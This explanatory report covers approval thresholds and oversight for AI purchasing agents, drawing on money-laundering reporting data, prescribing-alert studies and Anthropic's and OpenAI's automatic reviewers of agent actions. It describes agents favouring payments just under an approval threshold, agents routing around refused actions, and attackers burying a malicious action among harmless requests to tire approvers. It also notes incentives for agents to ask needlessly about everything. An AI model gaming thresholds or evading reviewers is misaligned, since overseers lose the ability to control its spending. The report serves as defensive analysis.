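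Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions* explains that a transaction in currency is a physical transfer of cash, so wire and electronic transfers do not count. The trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a tip would not have triggered a currency transaction report, but a customer who deposited $10,001 in banknotes would. An agent running a shop could still cause cash transactions, and possibly structuring, by telling staff to deposit the takings in amounts below $10,000.

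FinCEN once proposed requiring a report when transactions between customers of regulated firms and certain outside crypto wallets totalled more than $10,000 in 24 hours, according to CryptoSlate. This could have covered agents' payments, for example if an agent moved that much of a company's stablecoins to a wallet of its own. Gayed reports that FinCEN dropped the proposal in autumn 2026. For now, an American bank or wallet provider will normally report an agent's payments only if they look suspicious.

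### Warning signs that stop working

Banks look for suspicious payments partly by comparing them with what people normally do. Common warning signs include bursts of activity, payments at night, repeated identical amounts, many new payees, and money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. An agent making legitimate payments can trigger all of these in a single day. A rule that flagged any small business making more than 20 payments a day would flag the example company every working day, since its agent makes about 95.

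Comparing a customer's payments with its own history also becomes less reliable. When a company starts using a purchasing agent, its payments change overnight, and the bank may not know why until it asks. The comparison becomes useful again after a few months, but an upgrade to a new model can change the pattern again.

If the bank relaxed its rules for agents to reduce the false positives, criminals could make their payments look like an agent's. Suppose a launderer sets up a company whose agent "buys" data files at $12 each from a seller that the launderer also owns. With 1,800 purchases a month, it moves $21,600, and its payments look just like the example company's data fees. The total passes the $5,000 threshold for a suspicious activity report on the fifth working day, but lowering that threshold would achieve little because the bank has no reason to be suspicious. Ling and colleagues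 found that interested parties can manufacture x402 payments almost for free, which suggests that this method would also be cheap.

The bank can still check who owns the data seller, whether other customers buy from it, and whether the money returns to the buyer. These checks concern the relationship between payer and payee, so the speed and size of the payments matter little. But they may require information from several banks, and small payments usually lack the details that the travel rule requires for large ones.

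Several proposals would give the bank more information about an agent. Identity-verification firms such as Trulioo promote "know your agent" checks, which link an agent to a verified developer and user. Chan and colleagues' agent identifiers and AP2's signed mandates could also help. But the launderer could pass most of these checks, because the agent is theirs and has permission to buy the files. Evidence that the files exist and are worth $12 would be more useful.

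Lawmakers and regulators have so far focused on giving banks more freedom to choose their methods. The June letter from House members encouraged AI-driven monitoring, and the April proposal would give institutions considerable discretion over how they identify risks. But FinCEN says, as an example, that a programme would not be reasonably designed if an institution kept treating a new type of customer or activity as low-risk after its own testing found it to be high-risk. A bank that found criminals using agent-run accounts would have to change its controls, even though no rule specifies which warning signs it must use.

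## Have reporting thresholds in banking worked?

American banks and other firms filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or about 86,000 per working day. They also filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators never look at most of the currency transaction reports, yet most of the criminal cases that the IRS opens involve someone who already has a report on file. Whether the thresholds have worked therefore depends on what the reports are for. A company that sets thresholds for its agent also has to decide what its reports are for.

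### How much investigators use the reports

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports from fiscal years 2014–2023. Even among the oldest reports, from 2014, the share had reached only 7.6% by 2023. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. Across the portal and those systems, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

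The number of reports opened is an imperfect measure of how many were used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once from the portal without reading any of them, and the IRS system counts a report as opened if it loads on a page with other material. The count can also be too low, because the portal's search results show part of each report without recording it as opened.

Measures that start from investigations instead of reports give much higher figures.

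| Measure of use | Result | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports from 2014–2023 opened in FinCEN's portal | 5.4% | Whether anyone read them |
| IRS criminal investigations, fiscal 2025, that began with a report | 11.7% | Whether they would have begun anyway |
| IRS criminal investigations, fiscal 2025, with a report on the main subject | 88.6% | Whether the report helped |
| FBI investigations linked to reports | 15% (terrorism) to 48% (organised drug crime) | Whether the report helped |
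| EU reports that authorities investigated further | About 10% | Whether anyone was convicted |

These figures are compatible because banks file far more reports than the IRS opens investigations. Nearly every investigation can therefore involve a report even though nearly all reports go unopened. But a restaurant owner under investigation who banks a lot of cash will have reports on file even if those reports had nothing to do with the case. The 11.7% is a stricter measure. About nine in ten of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report, so cash reports started only about 1% of the agency's investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the Bank Secrecy Act, argues that the reports have become less valuable for the fourth year in a row.

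The European figure comes from Europol, the EU's police agency. TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework* notes that the figure had hardly changed since 2006. FinCEN also counts searches, 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, but it counts a search that finds nothing the same as one that solves a case.

In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called cash reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Agencies don't pay for the cash reports, so they have little reason to give any up.

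### What a higher cash threshold would change

The $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Raising it to $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65%. Raising the threshold for suspicious activity reports has a smaller effect. In an earlier study, GAO cited a FinCEN analysis in which doubling both thresholds would have removed 65% of banks' cash reports in 2018 but only 21% of their suspicious activity reports.

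Estimates of the savings vary widely. FinCEN's figures imply a cost of about $3.40 per cash report, while bankers who disputed those figures estimated $10 to $81. At the 2025 volume, the total would be between $73 million and $1.7 billion a year.

About three-quarters of the agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would harm their work. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations expected that raising it would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew of the threshold.

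The amount is also a poor guide to which reports investigators want. In 2023 they opened 3.4% of the cash reports for over $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. The type of business that filed the report made a bigger difference. Investigators opened 9.8% of recent reports from money services businesses and 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. Exempting well-established restaurants and petrol stations, as some investigators suggested to GAO, might therefore remove more useless reports and fewer useful ones than raising the threshold would.

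### How many reports are false alarms

Suspicious activity reports usually begin as alerts from a bank's monitoring software. Staff review the alerts, dismiss some and report others. Official statistics leave out the dismissed alerts. A software vendor's figures are a weak substitute, because the vendor can choose which customers to present. A dismissed alert also isn't necessarily a false positive, since the staff may have missed a crime.

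Italy has better data on the reports themselves. Its financial intelligence unit, which receives them, rates each one for risk using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examines data for 2012 and 2013. The unit rated half of the banks' reports from those years as low-risk, while the banks had rated only about 35% that way.

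Many of the reports therefore look weak to the people who have to act on them, even after the banks' staff have reviewed the alerts. The figure of one half is not quite a false-positive rate, though, because the ratings don't establish whether a payment was criminal.

### How fines can make reports useless

Authorities can fine a bank for failing to report money laundering, but they don't fine it for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2006) used a mathematical model to show how this imbalance can lead banks to raise so many false alarms that their reports become worthless.

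This example uses invented numbers but follows the model's logic. A bank handles 1,000 payments, and 100 of them are money laundering. If the bank checks the payments, it judges 80% of each kind correctly, so 80 laundering payments and 180 legal ones look suspicious. The bank can report a payment but cannot convey how suspicious the payment looks. The authority has time to investigate 185 payments, and an investigation always reveals whether a payment is laundering.

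Suppose the bank reports only the 260 payments that look suspicious. The authority investigates 148 of these and 37 of the other 740.

Whether the bank stops at 260 reports depends on the size of the fine. Among the 740 payments that look harmless, 20 are laundering. The authority investigates one in twenty of the 740, so the bank can expect one fine. It could avoid that fine by reporting the 740 payments as well, which would cost $37,000 if each report costs $50 to prepare. If the fine is more than $37,000, the bank saves money by reporting everything.

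The authority then has 1,000 reports and cannot tell strong suspicions from weak ones. It can only choose 185 at random.

| | Bank reports only what looks suspicious | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 260 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 31% | 10% |
| Investigations | 185 | 185 |
| Laundering payments found, on average | 46.5 | 18.5 |

Without any reports, the authority would also have found 18.5 laundering payments, and the bank would have saved the cost of preparing the reports.

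A fine can also be too low to make checking worthwhile. If checking costs $10 a payment, the bank spends $10,000 on checks and $13,000 on its 260 reports. If it neither checked nor reported, it could expect five fines instead of one. The bank therefore spends $23,000 to avoid four fines, which is worthwhile only if each fine is at least $5,750.

One remedy is to lower the fine to between $5,750 and $37,000. Another is to charge the bank for each report. A fee of $50 would double the cost of a report to $100 and raise the upper limit to $74,000, so a $50,000 fine would no longer make the bank report everything. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason to hold back weak reports. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which banks that report well face no fines.

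The model implies that fines for failing to report should be lower for more serious crimes. When laundering does more harm, the authority investigates more payments, so a bank that failed to report one is more likely to be caught. Unless the fine is lower, the bank will start reporting everything.

### What the evidence says about the model

Takáts found American data that fit the model. Fines increased about sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports each year, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. In *Remarks of William J. Fox*, FinCEN's then director acknowledged that institutions were engaging in "defensive filing", reporting activity that is not really suspicious.

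Banks' suspicious activity reports rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, but these national totals cannot establish that fines caused the increase. Officials and bankers interviewed for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* attributed it partly to enforcement actions against other banks, which is consistent with the model, and partly to automated monitoring, which flags more unusual activity than staff can find by hand.

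Gara and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing changes in reporting at inspected Italian banks with changes at similar banks that had no inspection. Their sample covered 736 banks, of which 325 had been inspected. An inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%. Reports that the authority rated high-risk and low-risk increased by similar amounts, whereas needless reporting should have added mostly weak reports. Most of the effect came from inspections that led to a reprimand, a sanction or similar action.

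This finding is compatible with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine reaches the upper limit, because the Italian banks may still have been below that limit. The inspectors also didn't choose banks at random, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the banks.

Another Italian study reached a less favourable conclusion. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined Italy's provinces in 2009–2012, after the country had given banks more discretion over what to report. The researchers concluded that bankers were probably reporting on weaker evidence, although fewer crimes went unreported. They measured both effects indirectly. They could not observe how much suspicion a bank required before reporting, so they estimated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crimes, and they inferred the fall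 in unreported crimes from their own model.

An area may also have many reports because it has more crime. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that American banks under pressure to make profits adopted lax reporting policies and attracted criminal customers, which led to more suspicious activity. If an authority responded to the many reports by lowering fines, it could make the problem worse.

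The Netherlands was long an exception to the rise in weak reports. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite a 2009 comparison by Unger and van Waarden, who found that Dutch over-reporting had fallen and quality had improved after a similar change in the rules. Dutch firms' reports of unusual transactions rose from 2.3 million in 2023 to almost 3.5 million in 2024, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025), but the total is a poor measure of their quality because the Dutch authority decides afterwards which transactions are suspicious.

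Together, the studies give good reason to believe that weak reports are common, but they don't establish that heavier fines are the main cause. None of them tests a fee per report.

### Staying below a known threshold

People who know a threshold can avoid it, for example by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 cases of suspected structuring a year in fiscal years 2019–2023, according to GAO. In 2023, more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports concerned structuring with sums below the cash threshold.

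These figures reflect banks' suspicions, not proven offences. Many bankers told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large cash transaction or break it into smaller ones. The figures also don't include an estimate of how many customers would have deposited slightly less than $10,000 anyway.

A company can test for avoidance more directly by comparing its agent's payments before and after it introduces a threshold. Suppose the example company's agent makes the following payments in the three months before and the three months after the company starts requiring approval above $1,000.

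| Size of payment | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| $900 to $1,000 | 18 | 30 |
| Over $1,000, up to $1,100 | 15 | 3 |

The total is still 33, but 12 payments seem to have moved below the threshold. The agent may have negotiated slightly lower prices or left delivery charges for a second payment. The company can look at those orders to find out. This test would miss an order split into much smaller payments, which only a cumulative threshold would catch.

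### The case for reports that nobody reads

Supporters of mass reporting argue that the threshold affects criminals even when nobody opens the reports. Officials at most of the agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports, and many thought this made the criminals easier to catch in other ways. Without a threshold, a launderer with $90,000 in cash could deposit it in one visit. Splitting it into ten deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report takes more work and may look suspicious to the bank. The argument is plausible, but the officials' accounts don't show how much crime the threshold prevents.

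A report may also become useful years after filing, because investigators mostly use cash reports as a searchable database. A deposit that looked harmless in 2014 may help to trace a suspect's accounts in 2023. Most of the use comes early, though. Investigators opened 5.7% of cash reports in the portal within three years of filing, and the share for the oldest reports had risen by only about two percentage points after nine years.

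The strongest argument for reporting is that investigators can connect reports from different institutions. FinCEN gives an annual award to investigators who have made good use of the reports. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions, in which investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of 437 per case. Agencies presumably nominate their best cases, so the average investigation probably gets less out of the reports. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes how FinCEN used suspicious activity reports to identify about $9 billion in possible Iranian shadow banking in 2024. A single bank would have seen only some of those payments.

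Large numbers of reports still cause problems for people who have to sort them as they arrive. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, quotes an IRS investigator: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." A database can hold millions of harmless reports as long as investigators can search it, but a team choosing this month's cases needs a shorter list.

### What a company can learn for its agent

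Most of the arguments for mass reporting are arguments for keeping searchable records, which the example company already has in its agent's log. The company can search the log years later, or look for connections between payments, without sending anyone a notice about each of the 2,000 payments a month. It can then limit reports and approval requests to payments that somebody might need to act on.

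The company also has a more complete view than a bank, because it can add up its agent's payments across every bank account, card and wallet it has given the agent. A bank sees only its own part of a customer's finances. American banks may share information about suspected laundering, but only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing.

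The company can also learn which of its rules work. A bank seldom finds out whether a customer it reported was a criminal, but the company can ask a supplier whether an invoice was genuine. Suppose its two rules produce these results over three months.

| Rule | Payments held | Wrong payments found | False positives | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | 60 | 1 | 98% | $4,000 |
| First payment to a new payee | 40 | 4 | 90% | $48 |

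The new-payee rule has fewer false positives, but the wrong payments it found were only $12 each. If the company judged the rules by false positives alone, it would drop the one that saved it the most money. One wrong payment in three months could be luck, so the company would need a longer record before changing either rule.

Takáts's model applies to agents as well. If a developer has to pay for an agent's wrong payments but not for its needless questions, the safest design for the developer is an agent that asks about everything. A company could create the equivalent of a reporting fee by counting needless questions against an agent when comparing products, or by giving a team a limited number of requests a week.

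Unlike the bank in the model, an agent can attach the invoice and explain what looks wrong. It could also rate how suspicious each payment is, but those ratings need checking against results. After an inspection, Italian banks rated a larger share of their reports high-risk, while the authority's own ratings showed no clear change. Similarly, if a developer corrects an agent for missing a bad payment, the agent might rate more payments high-risk without getting better at finding the bad ones.

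The law against structuring gives people a reason not to split their deposits, but the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent. If orders of $950 go through at once and orders of $1,050 wait a day for approval, an agent that tries to finish quickly may start to favor the smaller orders, even if nobody has told it to avoid the threshold. The company therefore has to check the payments for repeated orders just below the threshold, whatever the agent's reasons.

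Even a perfect log covers only one company, so a fraud is still worth reporting to a bank that may know of other victims. A report can also help recover the money. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud, including fraud through company email accounts, by alerting authorities abroad. In fiscal 2025 victims reported $362.6 million to it. Foreign partners froze about half of that and returned $95.5 million. The programme handled only 392 referrals, averaging about $925,000 each, so a company that lost $480 to a forged invoice would have to rely on its bank.

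## How many approval requests can a person judge well?

Holding a payment for approval helps only if the approver can recognise a wrong payment. The largest test of this skill comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files on its user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automatic check for subscribers on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change.

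### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its approval requests. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

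Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether a command may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

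Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits alert fatigue, but testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking them less often would probably not have made them good reviewers. Someone reviewing all of the example company's payments, about 95 a day, would pass the fiftieth request early in the afternoon.

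Anthropic also published data on its customers, who approve 97% of single requests. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most requests. At the example company, where 99% of payments are correct, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

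Switching off approval requests can let agents do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

Users treat larger decisions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user cares about. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. So the 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but weaker evidence that they find the errors in them.

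### Do the results apply to payments?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it to work alone. It also reports no false-positive rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that people approve requests out of habit, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

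The testers had little to lose, since the code was not theirs. A finance manager who would have to explain a missing $4,000 has more reason to look closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Data from real work support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less reliable because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

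Some payments are also easier to judge than commands. It takes some expertise to see that a line of code will delete a database, but anyone can see that a $4,000 payment is going to an unfamiliar company. A forged invoice in a familiar supplier's name is harder to spot, because the only thing wrong with it may be the account number.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many wrong payments people refuse when they are planted among an agent's requests. The nearest studies concern shopping. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking the agent's work at intervals, instead of only at the end, cut the time for the shopping task by 17%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study did not measure the share of errors people caught. Many participants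 considered shopping too trivial for frequent checks, although shopping agents often failed.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, partly because they stopped it whenever it did something unexpected. They almost always checked its work when it asked before placing an order. But they tended to look only at the product it had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." An approver who sees only the chosen offer is unlikely to notice that the agent is overpaying.

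*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives a rough idea of what occasional checking achieves. It simulates sellers and a shopping platform exploiting the weaknesses of an AI that recommends products. When shoppers ignored 10–20% of the recommendations and found the best product themselves, the harm fell by 9–20%. The reduction was roughly proportional because shoppers chose at random which recommendations to ignore, so checking suspicious ones first should reduce the harm more.

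### Drug warnings and security alerts

Hospitals have long studied a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, high doses and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates of 46% to 96%. But experts who reviewed the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. High override rates may therefore be due more to poor warnings than to careless doctors.

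Even the most serious warnings can be unhelpful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 "very severe" warnings at a teaching hospital and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the warnings, so refining one rule might have spared prescribers many of them. A company could likewise check whether one supplier or one rule causes most of its approval requests.

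The right number of warnings is still unknown, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. It cites a health system whose software interrupted staff 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours of their time. That averages just under five seconds per warning, enough time to dismiss a message but not to compare an invoice with a delivery note.

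The effect of a warning also depends on what the reader must do to get past it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that a Shanghai hospital's software had flagged.

| What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, after seeing a reminder | 52,146 | 1% |
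| Change the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Change the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the buttons do not explain the whole difference, and some of the prescriptions it stopped may have been sound. But a payment request that the approver can dismiss with one tap looks a lot like the reminder. Requiring the approver to state what the company is buying might make them look at the request, but only until they start typing the same phrase every time.

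Computer security teams face larger numbers. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were designed to catch, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. A large invoice held for exceeding a $1,000 threshold is often similar, because the rule works as intended and the payment is fine.

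Teams often respond by writing exceptions into their detection rules, and these exceptions accumulate and stay in place. At the example company, an exception for a trusted paper supplier would spare the approver many needless requests, but it would let through a forged invoice in that supplier's name. Limiting the exception to the supplier's known bank account and giving it an expiry date would reduce that risk.

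### Why most flags are wrong

Better software helps less than one might expect when errors are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, calls this a fundamental statistical obstacle. The same obstacle affects banks' monitoring of suspicious payments.

The example company makes 2,000 payments a month, and 20 of them are wrong. Suppose it has a rule that flags 90% of the wrong payments and only 5% of the good ones.

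| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good payments | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 flagged payments, or about 15%, are wrong. The rule seldom flags a good payment, but there are 99 good payments for every wrong one.

Making the rule catch all 20 wrong payments would raise the share of correct flags to only 17%. Reducing the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%, so the company should work on false positives first. If the agent improved so that only two payments a month were wrong, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and the approver would have even less reason to read them carefully.

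The 117 flags a month come to five or six requests per working day. If the approver recognised wrong payments at the same 17% rate as Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, they would stop only three of the 18 wrong payments. The approver might do better, because one flagged payment in six or seven is wrong, whereas the testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Checking each flagged payment properly would take just under six hours a month, at three minutes each.

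The company can measure its approvers' performance by borrowing Anthropic's method. Once a week, it could add a fake invoice to the requests, set the gateway never to pay it, and record whether the approver refuses it. Getting a useful figure would take several months, but it would describe the company's own staff and payments.

Criminals can also exploit an approver's limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, because no one had yet measured how quickly people tire when reviewing agents' actions. A fraudulent supplier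 could try this with many small invoices. Grouping requests by supplier would make the attempt easier to spot.

### Approving a plan or a budget

The company could replace most individual approval requests with a weekly plan. On Monday the agent might propose spending $400 on paper, $900 on data and $4,000 on a supplier invoice, and the manager would approve, change or reject the plan. The manager can spot a missing order or an implausible total more easily in a plan than in a stream of separate payments.

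The timing of approval requests matters too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, and slightly increased it when the mistake came late. A purchasing agent should therefore ask for approval before it negotiates with suppliers or fills a basket.

The gateway has to check each payment, including its bank account, against what the manager approved, just as it does for a single approval. A plan that lists all 95 of a day's payments is no easier for the manager to check than 95 separate requests.

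Presenting the information more clearly may not be enough to make people's judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Reviewers who make an effort can also miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected the results, but missed hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a good deal. An approver who opens every invoice may miss a forgery if they never compare the account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice. The request should include that comparison.

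### Daily digests and a right to cancel

A daily digest lists the day's payments in one message, ideally with the most unusual at the top. For the example company, it would contain about 95 payments, one of them wrong on average. A digest suits small card purchases but comes too late for payments that the company cannot reverse.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a software equivalent, in which a coding agent sees what each command has changed and can undo it. Where the harm was deleted or overwritten files, this cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 72% to 35%. On a broader set of tasks, which included leaks of passwords and other secrets that the agent could not undo, it did no better than having no check at all (21% against 20%). The agent reviewed its own work in this test, so an attentive manager might do better, at least with reversible payments.

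Delaying an irreversible payment gives people time to cancel it. The gateway could hold a $4,000 transfer until the next afternoon, then send it unless somebody objects. This takes less of the manager's time than a formal approval and leaves time to phone the supplier. A delay makes little sense for a $12 data file that the agent needs immediately.

The weakness of this approach is that silence counts as consent. The Shanghai hospital had a similar rule for some flagged prescriptions, which the system issued if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and the system issued 221 of those prescriptions. A company would allow much longer, but a criminal could send the invoice on the Friday before a holiday. Counting only working hours would help. For a large first payment to a new payee, it is safer not to pay until someone approves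 it.

### An AI reviewer that passes on doubtful cases

Another remedy is to let an AI model review the requests first and send a person only the ones it cannot settle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

OpenAI uses such a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the area where the agent may work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases and asked the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have asked the user 720 times.

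Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reduces false positives by checking actions in two stages. A fast, deliberately strict filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviews only the flagged actions, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. If a payment reviewer had the same error rates, which nobody has established, the example company would get these results each month.

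| | Wrong payments flagged | Good payments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule described earlier | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| Fast filter only | 19 | 168 | 10% |
| Both stages | 17 | 8 | 68% |

The approver would receive about one request per working day, and two-thirds of them would concern a real error. Three wrong payments would go through without anyone seeing them. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

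Miss rates depend heavily on the test.

| What the AI reviewer had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research on auto mode, after Anthropic had strengthened it | 7% |
| Invented cases in which OpenAI's agent went too far | 10% |
| Dangerous commands planted in Anthropic's tester study | 11% |
| Real cases in which Anthropic's agent went too far | 17% |
| Risky actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

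The last figure comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode. Each task made the user's aim clear, but not which files or systems the agent was allowed to touch. More than a third of the agent's actions were file edits that the classifier never checked. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the risky ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. A company would have the same kind of gap in coverage if its reviewer checked bank transfers but not purchases on prepaid accounts.

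In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had asked the agent to tidy up some code had not given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake by treating the instruction "pay this week's invoices" as consent to pay a supplier's new bank account.

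A reviewer also needs to see what a command does in order to judge it well. Wu and colleagues hid harmful code inside programs that the agent had a legitimate reason to run. When they used Auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, harm occurred in 63% of these tasks, compared with 72% when there was no reviewer. They then built a system that ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and told the reviewer what had changed. Harm fell to 8% of tasks, and the reviewer blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with harmless programs, compared with 62% when the same reviewer lacked that information.

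A company can't test a payment in a simulated bank, but it can give the reviewer facts from sources other than the invoice, such as the account the supplier used last time and whether the goods have arrived. It should also leave out the agent's arguments for paying. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

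Using a different model for the reviewer than for the agent it reviews may also help. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models can favour outputs that resemble their own. In Anthropic's shop, the AI "chief executive" was too lenient with the AI shopkeeper, which ran on the same model.

An AI reviewer also needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. On 2,000 payments a month, the difference would be 192 requests. A company choosing between reviewers should compare how many cases each one sends to people, as well as how often it is right.

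The company also needs a limit on repeated refusals, since a manipulated agent may keep trying. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A payment gateway could stop the agent at a similar limit and show the approver all the refused requests together, since they may reveal more than the latest request alone.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves, and some of its customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for routine work but checks every action by hand when the agent is changing live systems. The example company's 20 large invoices come to about one per working day, so a person has time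 to compare each with its delivery note and phone the supplier if the bank account has changed.

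## At what amount should an agent have to ask?

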